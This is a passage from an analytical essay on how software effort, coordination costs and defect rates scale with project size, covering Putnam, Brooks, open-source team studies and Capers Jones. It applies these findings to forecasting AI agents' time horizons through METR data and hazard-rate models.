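A worse problem is that effort appears on both axes. A project that happens to take a lot of effort automatically has low productivity and high "difficulty", so the line slopes downwards even if time pressure has no effect. In *Putnam's Effort-Duration Trade-Off Law*, Suelmann (2014) showed by simulation that Putnam's method finds a trade-off even in unrelated random numbers.

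This effect can produce a trade-off as steep as Putnam's by chance alone. If size, effort and duration are independent random numbers, and durations vary a third as much as efforts on a logarithmic scale, the method gives a p of 0.69 and a "law" in which effort varies as 1/duration^4.5.

The pattern didn't appear in a larger dataset of 47 commercial projects, which Ross Jeffery collected in 1987. When Shape of Code plotted their productivity against difficulty, the points looked randomly scattered. In Jeffery's regression, productivity varied as duration^−0.05 for a given effort, whereas Putnam's equation requires duration^1.33.

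In QSM's *Familiar Metric Management*, Putnam defended the equation as one that worked in practice, though not exact like Newton's laws. He said the original projects were unusually alike, which made the exponents easier to see. That doesn't answer Suelmann's objection, because having effort on both axes changes the slope of the fitted line however alike the projects are. Rushing a project probably does take extra effort, but these data can't show how much, so there is little reason to believe the size^0.6 prediction for lone workers.

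### Brooks's law

Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks explained it with a job estimated at 12 person-months, which a manager gives to three people for four months. They reach the first month's milestone only after two months. If the rest of the estimate is right, nine person-months of work remain with two months to go. Finishing on time requires four and a half people, so the manager adds two.

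The newcomers need training. If one of the original three spends the third month teaching them, only two people make progress that month, leaving seven person-months of work. The manager also has to redivide the job among five people instead of three, which wastes some finished work and lengthens the final testing. Communication increases too, because the number of pairs who may need to talk rises from three to ten. Brooks concluded that the project would be just as late as if nobody had joined.

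Brooks's numbers don't quite show this. Five people would need 1.4 months to do the seven person-months of work left after month three, so they would finish 4.4 months after the start. The original three people would have taken five months. Repartitioning and communication would have to add three person-months, or 43% of the remaining work, to cancel the benefit. That is possible, but Brooks didn't measure how much work they add.

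Brooks also considered the case in which the whole estimate was half of what the project needed, but left the calculation to the reader. After two months, eighteen person-months remain, and the manager adds six people. If each of the original three spends the third month training two of them, the team makes no progress that month, then finishes in two more, five months after the start. The original three alone would finish eight months after the start. Brooks was sure the larger team would finish even later, but that would require repartitioning and communication to add more than 27 person-months, which would more than double the remaining work.

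So the law is most plausible when little work remains, because newcomers then have little time to repay their training. A simulation by Hsia and colleagues supports this. As *Teaching Theorizing in Software Engineering Research* (2024) reports, they found that each project has a point before which adding enough people can still rescue the deadline. A critical article in Communications of the ACM (2019) makes a related point, that Brooks was writing only about late projects and that it is a mistake to apply his law to staffing in general. (Brooks himself said he was "oversimplifying outrageously".)

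Projects that stay on schedule also have to train new people. Brooks quotes an estimate that long projects lose 20% of their staff each year. At that rate, COCOMO II's example project, with about 20 people for 30 months, would lose about ten people and have to train their replacements. Brooks also quotes a Bell Labs manager who thought a large project could expand its staff by at most 30% a year, which means a team would take more than two and a half years to double.

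Brooks had some data on interaction and productivity, but they don't separate coordination between programmers from the difficulty of the system itself. On nine large IBM systems, programmers produced about 10,000 instructions per person-year where there were very few interactions, 5,000 where there were some, and 1,500 where there were many, but these categories counted interactions between parts of the system as well as between programmers. Bell Labs had four programs of similar size, and the two with more people and more modules had much lower productivity. Brooks couldn't tell whether the larger teams lowered productivity or were assigned because the programs were harder.

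### Output per developer in open-source projects

Open-source projects keep a public record of every *commit*, a set of changes that a developer submits together, so researchers can measure the output of thousands of developers. Two groups with links to ETH Zurich measured it and reached opposite conclusions. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) compares the two studies, and the table below combines its account with a later replication.

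| | Scholtes and colleagues | Sornette and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 58, all with more than 50 contributors | 164 chosen at random, most with fewer than 50 |
| Output | Characters changed, or commits, in 7 days | Files changed in 5 days |
| Team size | Everyone who committed in the past 295 days | Everyone who committed in the same 5 days |
| When the team doubles | Output per active developer falls by 15% (commits) or 22% (characters) | Output per active developer rises by 26% |

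*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (2014), by Sornette's group, reports that doubling the number of active developers multiplies total output by about 2.5.

Both groups of researchers later suggested that they disagreed because they had studied different projects, since small teams might gain from extra members while large ones lose. Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* by applying each group's method to the other's projects. They then removed a bias they had found in each method. The table shows in how many projects output rose more than proportionally with team size.

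| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's, original | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, without the significance filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, original | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The method matters more than the choice of projects. Sornette's group had averaged several slopes for each project, using only those that differed from zero with high statistical significance. This excluded the small slopes and raised the average. Scholtes's group had included each project's first months on GitHub, when one or two people often upload code they wrote earlier, which makes very small teams look extremely productive.

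Removing both biases closes only about half the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from how each group defined a team. Scholtes counts someone who made one small fix nine months ago as a team member even if they contribute nothing this week, which lowers output per member. In Sornette's data, more developers are active in a busy week before a release and each of them does more, so output per person rises even if they don't help one another. Maillart and Sornette suggest another possible explanation, that a larger group is more likely to include one of the few developers who do most of the work in open source.

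The best single estimate comes from Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022). *Big Data = Big Insights?* studied 201 projects, chosen so that small and large teams were both well represented, with teams of 2 to 1,711 members. It measured output over 42-week periods in eight ways, from the number of commits to the complexity of the code changed. By every measure, larger teams produced less per member. Teams twice the size produced 13% to 21% less per member.

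The paper's headline figure is higher, at 22–30%, because it adjusts for how developers collaborate, including how many colleagues' code each developer edits. But someone who writes more code will usually edit more people's code, so this adjustment partly controls for output. The unadjusted figures are better for predicting what happens as teams grow. Even so, team size explained at most 11% of the variation in output before the adjustment.

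*Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the analysis on ten of these projects, using four different programs to extract the data. Output per member again fell as teams grew, whichever program was used. When output was measured by the number of functions changed, doubling the team was associated with a fall of 46–48%, compared with 18% in the original 201 projects. The evidence that output per member falls as teams grow therefore seems fairly secure for open source, but the size of the fall depends a lot on which projects researchers include and how they process the data.

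### Team size in company projects

Companies have fewer casual contributors, but their data have another problem, which is that effort is average team size multiplied by duration. QSM's *Small Teams Deliver Lower Cost, Higher Quality* reports a median team of 4 people on the best projects and 17 on the worst, but it defines the best projects as those that took unusually little effort and time for their size. A project that takes a quarter of the usual effort in half the usual time must have a team half the usual size, whether or not the small team caused its success.

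Pendharkar, Rodger and Subramanian (2008), in *An empirical study of the Cobb–Douglas production function properties of software development*, studied whether effort depends on software size and team size through a formula of this kind:

effort = a × size^p × team^q

They used data on more than 500 projects. Managers give bigger teams to projects that they expect to be hard, rather than assigning team sizes at random, so team size partly reflects difficulty that the size measure misses. This makes q too high as a measure of the effort that coordination adds, and p too low as the size exponent for a lone worker. The same bias probably affects the estimates by Comstock and colleagues, whose model also included both project size and team size.

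### Delay and failures when people must coordinate

Herbsleb and Mockus studied single changes to a program instead of whole projects. Their paper, *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, covers every change made over two years in two departments of the telecoms company Lucent. One department had sites in Britain, Germany and India, and the other in the United States and Ireland.

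| | Changes studied | Average time, one site | Average time, several sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 2,227 | 5 days | 12.7 days |
| Department B | 4,974 | 7 days | 18 days |

Changes that involved several sites took about two and a half times as long as changes made at one site. But after the researchers controlled for the number of people involved, the size of the change and the number of modules it touched, working across sites made no significant difference. Their explanation is that work across sites brings in more people, and the additional people cause the delay. They developed this explanation using department A, then confirmed it in department B.

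A survey in department A suggests how the delays arise. About twice a month, developers had to wait for information or a decision from colleagues at their own site, and they waited about as often for colleagues at other sites. Local waits averaged 0.9 days and remote waits 2.4 days. In a typical week, a developer dealt with 16 people locally and 5 at other sites.

These are delays in calendar time, and a developer waiting for an answer can work on something else, so changes might take much longer without needing much more labour. Harder changes may also need both more people and more time, and counting files and modules can't fully rule that out.

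Poor coordination also causes faults. Cataldo and Herbsleb's *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* compared the coordination developers needed with the coordination that took place. It assumed that two developers needed to coordinate if they worked on files that tend to change together, then looked for signs that they had, such as belonging to the same team or discussing the change online. The paper calls the degree of match *socio-technical congruence*.

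Cataldo and Herbsleb studied a data storage system with 114 developers and 5 million lines of code, and a car maker's supplier with 380 developers and 7 million lines. In both, larger gaps between needed and actual coordination were associated with significantly more failures, and productivity was higher when the two matched better. The supplier had a mature product and well-established processes, so these apparently don't remove the problem. They also cite evidence that modular designs can encourage teams to assume they are more independent than they are, which causes trouble when the teams combine their work.

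More communication isn't always a good sign. *Development Bursts, Socio-Technical Congruence, and Delivery* reports that in open-source projects, higher congruence (a closer match between the coordination the work requires and the communication that takes place) went with less reliable delivery, after adjusting for how much coordination the work required. This may be because people talk more when the work is going badly.

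### What would remain for one worker

Time sheets give one estimate of how much effort coordination takes. Herbsleb and Mockus cite time sheets from an eight-month telecoms project, on which meetings and discussions took about half of everyone's time in the first month and about a tenth in the last, with an average of perhaps 30%. If a team of 20 spends 30% of its hours this way and a lone worker spends none, coordination multiplies effort by 1/0.7, or 1.43. This is equivalent to effort per unit of output growing as team size to the power 0.12. The unadjusted open-source figures from Gote and colleagues correspond to powers between 0.20 and 0.34.

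To convert such a power, g, into an effect on the size exponent b, one can use COCOMO II's schedule equation, by which team size grows as effort^0.68. A little algebra then gives

exponent for a lone worker = b × (1 − 0.68g)

The table applies this to the range of 0.9 to 1.2 that cost data allow for b, and to the best guess of 1.05.

| Source of g | g | If b = 0.9 | If b = 1.05 | If b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
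| No coordination cost | 0 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Time sheets | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| Open source, smallest fall | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| Open source, largest fall | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The open-source rows probably overstate the cost for companies, because casual contributors make large open-source teams look unproductive. The time-sheet row may overstate it too, since a lone worker would still have to think through some of what a team settles in meetings. COCOMO II itself attributes less to teamwork. Only one of its five scale factors, team cohesion, is directly about people working together, and setting it to zero lowers the average project's b from 1.10 to 1.07. (The modelers decided in advance which factors would change the exponent, so this is weak evidence too.)

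A reasonable guess is that a lone worker's exponent is close to 1, though anything from about 0.8 to 1.1 is hard to rule out. If it is close to 1, coordination could account for all of the modest diseconomy of scale in the cost data.

The little direct evidence on lone programmers suggests a higher figure. *The Mythical Man-Month* cites an experiment in which programs averaging 3,200 words took one programmer about 178 hours, while a program half as long took less than a quarter of the time, which implies an exponent above 2. Brooks took this as a sign that effort rises disproportionately even when a programmer communicates only with "his memories". But he admitted that the problems weren't strictly comparable, and two early studies of projects with teams found exponents of only about 1.5, so the longer programs were probably also harder.

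Giving one person unlimited time would also create problems that these data don't show. COCOMO II's 100,000-line example would take one person 49 years. By then, they would have forgotten why they wrote much of the code, and the users would want different software. Companies don't run such projects, so nobody can compare a lone worker with a team on a very large program. A fast agent could avoid much of the wait, but it might still forget why it wrote the code.

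If agents did avoid all human coordination costs, the effect on time horizons would be moderate. METR's tasks were each timed on one person, so the current doubling time of 3.6 months reflects little or no coordination. Once tasks are large enough for teams, and forecasters count the whole team's hours, the doubling time would shorten to about 3.3 months under the time-sheet estimate and 2.8 months under the highest open-source estimate. It is fairly safe to say that coordination takes people some extra time, but the studies can't establish which figure is closer to the truth, because companies and volunteers don't choose projects at random.

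## Do defects and failures rise with project size?

Someone who works alone avoids meetings but still has to find their own mistakes. If larger programs have more defects per line, finding those defects takes a larger share of the effort, for agents as well as for people. Researchers usually measure *defect density*, the number of defects per thousand lines of code or per function point.

Some researchers compare modules within a program, and others compare whole programs. A program can grow tenfold without any of its modules getting longer, so finding few defects per line in long modules doesn't show that large programs also have few defects per line.

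### Defects in short and long modules

Several early studies found that short modules were more fault-prone than long ones, although programmers often assume the opposite. *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2000) reviews this work. In 1984, Basili and Perricone reported more faults per line in the smaller modules of a Fortran project. Other researchers found a U-shaped curve, and in 1997 Les Hatton put the best size at 200 to 400 lines in any language. He thought that larger modules overflow a programmer's short-term memory. Sheffield Hallam University's *Component size* suggests that very small modules have more faults because they need many complicated connections to one another.

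The evidence for a best module size was never very consistent. Other estimates ranged from 83 statements in Ada to 877 lines in Jovial, and Fenton and Ohlsson found no clear relation between module size and defect density in a system at Ericsson.

Much of the pattern may come from arithmetic. Density is defects divided by size, so a plot of density against size has size on both axes, much as Putnam's plot had effort on both. Suppose three modules have 4, 5 and 6 defects, and these counts are unrelated to the modules' lengths. The table shows the density each module would have with each count.

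| Module length | Defects per KLOC if it has 4 | If it has 5 | If it has 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lines | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 400 lines | 10 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 1,600 lines | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

No matter which module has which count, the shortest module has the highest density and the longest has the lowest. El-Emam's group shows that this happens whenever defects grow more slowly than size, and cites simulations by Rosenberg that gave the same result. They also apply the method to lung cancer deaths. These rise steadily with packs smoked per day, but dividing them by packs makes the lightest smokers appear to be at the greatest risk and three-quarters of a pack a day look like the healthiest amount.

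The smoking example is a little unfair to the density studies, because a program needs a certain amount of code, while nobody has to smoke a fixed number of cigarettes. If every module got about five defects whatever its length, writing 1,600 lines as sixteen short modules would produce about 80 defects, compared with about five for one long module. Density would then be the right measure. But a plot of density can't show that splitting a module causes the extra defects, because short modules may do different work, such as connecting other parts of the program.

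El-Emam and colleagues also tested whether faults jump once a class (a module in an object-oriented language) exceeds some threshold size. They used two C++ systems and a Java word processor, with 326 classes in total, and counted only faults that had caused failures in real use. They found no threshold in any of them. Koru and colleagues (2009) later found that the number of defects in a module grows more slowly than the module's size.

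Fault counts also depend on how thoroughly the code was tested. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* describes two releases of a major system in which almost all the faults found in testing were in modules that later had almost no faults in operation. A module with a high fault density may therefore just have been tested more thoroughly.

### Defects in whole projects

The best-known figures for whole projects come from Capers Jones, a consultant who began studying defects at IBM in the 1970s. He counts defects in requirements, design, documents and code, plus those that programmers introduce while fixing others. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, gives an American average of 5.0 defects per function point, of which developers remove 85% before delivery.

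Jones also has a rule of thumb that the number of defects is roughly the number of function points raised to the power 1.25. A project ten times as large would then have 10^1.25 = 17.8 times as many defects, or 78% more per function point. Jones (2012), in *Software Quality Metrics*, estimates that finding and fixing bugs is 30% of a project's cost. If that cost rises in line with the number of defects, effort per function point would rise by 23%. This corresponds to a size exponent b of 1.09, almost exactly COCOMO II's figure for an average project. Defects alone could then explain the modest diseconomy of scale that most cost models assume.

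But Jones's other figures don't fit the rule very well. The table compares the rule with the densities he uses elsewhere, including in *Early Sizing and Early Risk Analysis for Software Projects* and *Preventing Software Failure*.

| Project size in function points | Defects per function point by the 1.25 rule | Other figures from Jones |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 3.8 and 5.0 in worked examples |
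| 10,000 | 10 | 4.0 for successful projects, 6.0 in a typical bad case, 7.0 for failed projects |

At 10,000 function points, the rule predicts 10 defects per function point, but the highest density Jones reports seeing at that size is about 7. Comparing either of his 1,000-point examples with the typical bad case implies an exponent between 1.08 and 1.20. Even this range may be too high, because it compares ordinary small projects with a badly run large one.

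Outsiders can check little about Jones's figures beyond whether they agree with one another. He says the averages come from more than 13,000 projects, but those records aren't public, and he notes that companies with benchmark data usually share it only with subscribers. Several tables in *Software Quality Metrics* come from his commercial estimating tool, so they show his model's predictions rather than measurements. Kelly writes in *More facts and figures from Capers Jones* that Jones readily admits that less than 1% of the data needed for firm conclusions is available.

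QSM's *Software Estimation Best Practices* reports the opposite pattern in 100 IT projects, where average defect density fell as projects got larger. This analysis also plots defects per line against lines, so it has the same problem as the module studies. The recorded density for large systems will also be too low if companies test them less thoroughly per line. QSM suggests that the real cause of defects may be how many connections a piece of code has, not how long it is. If so, two programs of the same size could have very different defect densities, and the average effect of size would depend on how well designers keep modules apart.

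### Late and cancelled projects

Jones's figures for failed projects rise more clearly with size. He says projects below 100 function points have few risks, while about 35% of those above 10,000 function points (over a million lines of C) are never finished. Elsewhere, he gives a 50% failure rate for systems of about that size. In *Project Management*, Jones examined 250 projects around or above 10,000 function points between 1995 and 2004 and judged only about 25 successful.

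These numbers differ partly because "never finished" is a much worse outcome than "not successful". A comparison in *early software estimation* (mperry, 2012), quoted from a book by Jones, is the most useful because it applies the same definition at two project sizes. About 38% of projects with 1,000 function points were late or cancelled, compared with 72% of projects with 10,000.

That is a big increase, but much smaller than it would be if every function point added the same independent risk. A 10,000-point project would then be like ten 1,000-point projects that all had to finish on time. With a 62% chance for each, fewer than 1 in 100 large projects would finish on time, whereas in Jones's data 28% did. Companies presumably manage large projects more carefully, and can recover from many problems before the deadline.

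Whether a project is late also depends on its original estimate. If managers are more optimistic about large projects than small ones, large projects will be late more often even if the work goes equally well. Critics have made the same point about the Standish Group, a research firm whose surveys are a common source of failure rates. McConnell (1998), for example, cites its finding that companies cancelled about 30% of some 8,000 projects. Its reports also label projects as successful or "challenged" depending on whether they meet their original targets. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, objected that these labels mostly measure how good the estimates were. A company that doubles all its estimates will look more successful even if its software is no better.

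Average overruns can also be misleading. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, studied 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. But one project in six overran by 200% on average. Those extreme cases account for more than the whole average, so the other projects must have come in about 8% under budget. A forecaster who knows only the average would expect most projects to overrun moderately, which isn't what happened. (These figures aren't broken down by size, so they don't show whether large projects are more likely to be extreme.)

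Cancelled projects add to the cost of large software, and records of finished projects leave that cost out. Jones estimates that an average 10,000-point project costs $20 million if completed and $26 million if cancelled, because managers usually give up late. If companies cancel 35% of such projects, they spend $34 million for each one delivered, 70% more than the delivered project itself costs. If they rarely cancel projects a tenth of that size, counting the cancelled work would add about 0.2 to the exponent relating cost to size.

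METR's time horizons also leave out failed attempts, because METR averages only the times of people who succeed. A year-long project that people often abandon would have the same length on METR's scale as one they nearly always finish. Long tasks could therefore be harder for agents than their measured length suggests.

Jones doesn't think large projects are bound to fail. In a 2006 article in CrossTalk, a defence software journal, he wrote that it is "not a law of nature" for software to be late, cancelled or unreliable. He blamed bad estimates, changing requirements and poor quality control. Agents may share some of these problems, but executives don't have to persuade them to accept impossible deadlines.

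### Agent-written code after repeated changes

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a program and a single change to make, so they can't show whether a careless design causes trouble later. Benchmarks from 2026 instead make agents build on their own work.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems, each divided into several checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and must extend its existing code. The specifications define what the program should do but leave its internal structure to the agent, so a shortcut that works at the first checkpoint can make the fourth much harder.

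None of the 15 agents solved any problem from start to finish, and the best one passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. This is not strong evidence that errors accumulate. With about five checkpoints per problem, an agent with a constant 14.8% chance at each would almost never pass them all, even if its code never got worse. Showing accumulation would require comparing later checkpoints with equally difficult ones that start from clean code.

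The comparison with human code is more informative. The benchmark measures *verbosity* (redundant or duplicated code) and *erosion* (the concentration of complexity in a few tangled functions). The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. The human projects also got worse less often over time, and by less. Neither measure counts defects, and open-source projects that survive long enough to study are probably better than average. Still, an agent that keeps adding redundant code has more to read before each change, which is one way difficulty for agents could grow faster than human effort as a project grows.

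Orlanski and colleagues also cite a 98-milestone benchmark by Deng and colleagues, in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38% when agents had to work on a continuously changing program instead of isolated tasks. Unrepaired mistakes from earlier milestones would be enough to explain a fall of this size, even if agents didn't get worse as they went. If agents get each milestone right 80% of the time on its own, but passing it also depends on three earlier ones being right, the pass rate would be 0.8^4, or 41%.

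A benchmark's design determines whether agents get a chance to repair faults they introduce. In each round, *SWE-CI* (2026) compares the current program with a finished target version and derives the next requirement from the difference. The agent changes the code, and the cycle repeats. If an agent breaks something that the tests cover, the fault can come back as part of a later requirement. This resembles maintenance by a team with good automatic tests, while a benchmark that moves on to new features without checking for such faults is more like maintenance by a team without those tests.

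Agents have improved considerably since these benchmarks appeared in March 2026, so the pass rates are probably out of date. The gap in code quality may last longer, because training that rewards agents for passing current tests does little to encourage code that is easy to change later.

### How testing changes the result

Across whole projects, defects probably grow slightly faster than size. An exponent of about 1.1 seems reasonable given Jones's figures. QSM's projects suggest the opposite, and neither dataset is good enough to settle the question.

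Testing and review have a much larger effect. At 10,000 function points, Jones's successful projects have 4.0 defects per function point and developers remove 95% of them, leaving 0.2. Failed projects have 7.0 and developers remove 80%, leaving 1.4. That is a sevenfold difference between projects of the same size, whereas the 1.25 rule predicts only a 78% rise in density when a project grows tenfold. (Part of the difference is circular, because a project with many serious defects is more likely to count as a failure.)

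Better testing could therefore cancel the effect of size on density fairly easily. If the 1.25 rule is right, developers who remove 85% of defects from a small project would have to remove 91.6% from one ten times as large to deliver the same density. Delivering the same *total* number of defects would be much harder, because they would have to remove 99.2%, slightly more than the best rate Jones has observed. The total matters more when a single serious fault makes the whole project fail. However, Jones classes only 10–20% of the defects that reach customers as fairly serious.

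Whether the tests cover old code also matters when an agent builds a program over many rounds. Suppose each round adds ten new defects, and every existing defect misleads the agent into making another 0.2 on average. The table uses these invented numbers to show how much the outcome depends on testing. In the last two rows, tests catch half of the defects they cover, and the agent fixes those correctly.

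| What the agent tests in each round | Defects after 10 rounds | Defects after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 260 | 1,867 |
| New code only | 80 | 286 |
| The whole program | 12 | 12 |

Without tests, doubling the size of the program multiplies its defects by seven. Testing only the new code slows the growth in defects, but they still grow faster than the program. When the agent tests everything in every round, the number of defects levels off and defect density falls as the program grows. With these numbers, tests prevent runaway growth as long as they catch more than a sixth of all defects in each round.

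Real tests would do worse than the last row suggests, because running the same test again won't find a defect it missed the first time. According to Jones, *regression tests*, which check that old features still work, find an average of 35% of defects. He thinks testing has to be combined with automatic code analysis and careful reading by other people. In one of his worked examples, adding both raises the share of defects removed from 86.6% to 99.5% and slightly lowers the total cost. Agents can read code far more cheaply than people can, which should make this kind of review practical on much larger programs. But if the reviewer is a copy of the agent that wrote the code, it may overlook the same mistakes.

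Some defects are also much harder to catch than others. The percentages below, for the three main sources of defects, are calculated from Jones's American averages.

| Source of the defect | Share of all defects made | Share of these that developers miss | Share of all defects delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 35% | 5% | 12% |
| Design | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Requirements | 20% | 23% | 31% |

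Coding mistakes are the most common kind of defect, but they make up only 12% of the defects that reach customers. Mistakes in requirements and design make up more than half. An automated test written from a wrong requirement can't catch the mistake. Agents that port an existing program avoid most of this problem because they can compare their version with the original. If the program is new and its users are unsure what they want, defects could still increase faster than program size, even if the agent's code passes every test.

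## Do an agent's failures accumulate with task length?

A mistake ruins a project only if nobody fixes it in time. How long a task an agent can finish therefore depends on how often it makes mistakes that it never puts right, and on whether this becomes more or less likely as the task goes on. Statisticians ask the same question about patients and machine parts, and forecasters have borrowed their main tool, the *hazard rate*. For an agent, this is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. (As on METR's scale, these are minutes of human working time.)

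### A constant hazard rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility, which is that the hazard rate never changes. Suppose a task consists of one-minute subtasks, and the agent has a 1.15% chance of failing each one, whatever happened before. If a single failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing a task of t minutes is 0.9885^t. That comes to 50% at one hour, 25% at two hours and about 6% at four. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h, the general formula is

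chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so Ord calls h the agent's half-life. Under this formula, an agent with a 50% chance of getting one day's work right has only a 25% chance of getting two days' work right, because it has to succeed on both days.

It also predicts the horizons at other success rates. An agent with an 80% chance on one stretch of work has a 0.8³ = 51% chance of getting through three of them, so its 80% horizon must be about a third of its 50% horizon (the exact ratio is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322). The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

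Ord thought this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, which has an extra parameter. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and the typical ratio in METR's original paper was a fifth. Ord attributed Claude's difference to noise, but in hindsight it was an early sign that success falls less steeply with task length than the formula implies.

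### A falling hazard rate

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task:

chance of success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale and k is the *shape parameter*. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

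In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI system. Leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had a value of about 0.37. Ord accepted the result in February. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and gave 0.6 as a typical value.

The Weibull formula is equivalent to 0.5^((t/h)^k). At four times the horizon, the chance of success with k = 1 is 0.5^4, or 6%. With k = 0.6, 4^0.6 is 2.3, so the chance is 0.5^2.3, or 20%. The table gives the chances for other lengths.

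| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

If two agents have the same horizon, the one with a falling hazard is more reliable than one with a constant hazard on tasks longer than that horizon, but less reliable on shorter tasks. An agent with a one-week horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 35 minutes if its hazard were constant, but only up to two minutes if its hazard fell with k = 0.6. Nobody has measured which is right. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. METR's logistic curve fits the existing data slightly better than the Weibull, and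 Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. He concluded that horizons at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain".

The figure for people comes from the same kind of data. People succeeded about half the time on METR's tasks that were an hour and a half long. At 12 hours, they still succeeded more than 20% of the time, while a constant hazard would imply 6%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the human curve also pools people of different abilities, and those who succeed at long tasks are probably more able. Each agent has its own curve, so pooling can't lower an agent's k, and it may explain some of the gap between 0.6 and 0.37.

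### Do agents settle in, or were the surviving tasks easier?

However, tasks also differ in difficulty, which can make an agent's hazard seem to fall when it doesn't. Hamilton's result may mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work, because they learn their way around the code and catch early misunderstandings. It could also mean that some tasks are much easier than others of the same length, and the easier ones make up most of the long tasks that agents complete.

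GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon, which divided about equally into always solved, never solved and mixed, show how large these differences are. Suppose longer tasks come in the same three kinds, and that on the mixed kind the agent has a constant hazard with a half-life of h. Its average success rate is then

1/3 + 1/3 × 0.5^(t/h)

This is 50% at the horizon and still 35% at four times the horizon, compared with 6% if all tasks were alike. The hazard seems to fall steeply, yet the agent never gets any safer within a task. (Real long tasks wouldn't keep the same three kinds in the same proportions, so 35% is an illustration and not a forecast.)

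Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, by Ruiqi Zhao, makes it precise. If an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards would produce exactly METR's curve. The curve is also compatible with a hazard that rises within each task. In one simulation where tasks varied in difficulty but each had a constant hazard, a Weibull fit gave k = 0.53, lower than the values Hamilton found for leading agents.

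How these differences are modelled also changes the estimated horizons. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, refitted the data with a separate difficulty for each task. In that fit, success on a task of typical difficulty follows a different curve from average success over all tasks, and Zhao reports that the difference changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

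Repeated attempts at the same task help distinguish the two readings, and METR normally runs each agent six times on each task. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving every task of a given length, it will succeed twice in a row on 25% of those tasks. If it always solves half of them and never solves the other half, it will succeed twice in a row on 50%. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs all gave the same result in 83% of cases, while independent runs would have done so in about 60%. So a lot of the variation comes from the task, and much less from luck during the attempt.

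Zhao used these repeats to estimate how the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task, because both require two hours of work without a failure. If succeeding twice is more likely, the hazard rises within tasks. The main analyses of METR's data showed no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any agent. There was statistically clear evidence of a rising hazard for nine of the ten leading agents in the newer data.

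That second result is fragile. It disappeared for all ten agents when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. It also relies on the assumptions that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. The evidence is good enough to reject Hamilton's k as a measure of how agents behave during a task, but not to replace it with another number.

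### What the shape implies for progress

The shape of the hazard affects how much agents have to improve to double their horizon. Dividing the hazard by some factor at all times multiplies every horizon by the same factor only if the hazard is constant within each task, though tasks can differ in difficulty. For example, halving a hazard with k = 0.6 at every moment multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or 3.2. In the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord wrote that the two factors are equal whatever the curve's shape, which is incorrect when the hazard changes within a task.

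| Hazard within a task | Cut in the hazard needed to double the horizon |
|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 34% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% |
| Rising (k = 1.5) | 65% |

For any constant k, each doubling of the horizon requires the same percentage cut in the hazard, so the horizon grows exponentially if agents' hazards fall by a steady percentage each month. A hazard that falls during a task would make that growth faster, as a size exponent above 1 does, but not superexponential. Superexponential growth would then require k to decrease as agents improve. Ord saw little change in k over several years of models. In METR's original data, the 50% and 80% horizons also doubled at almost the same rate (every 212 and 213 days), which suggests that the success curve stretched without changing shape.

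### Experiments with many easy steps

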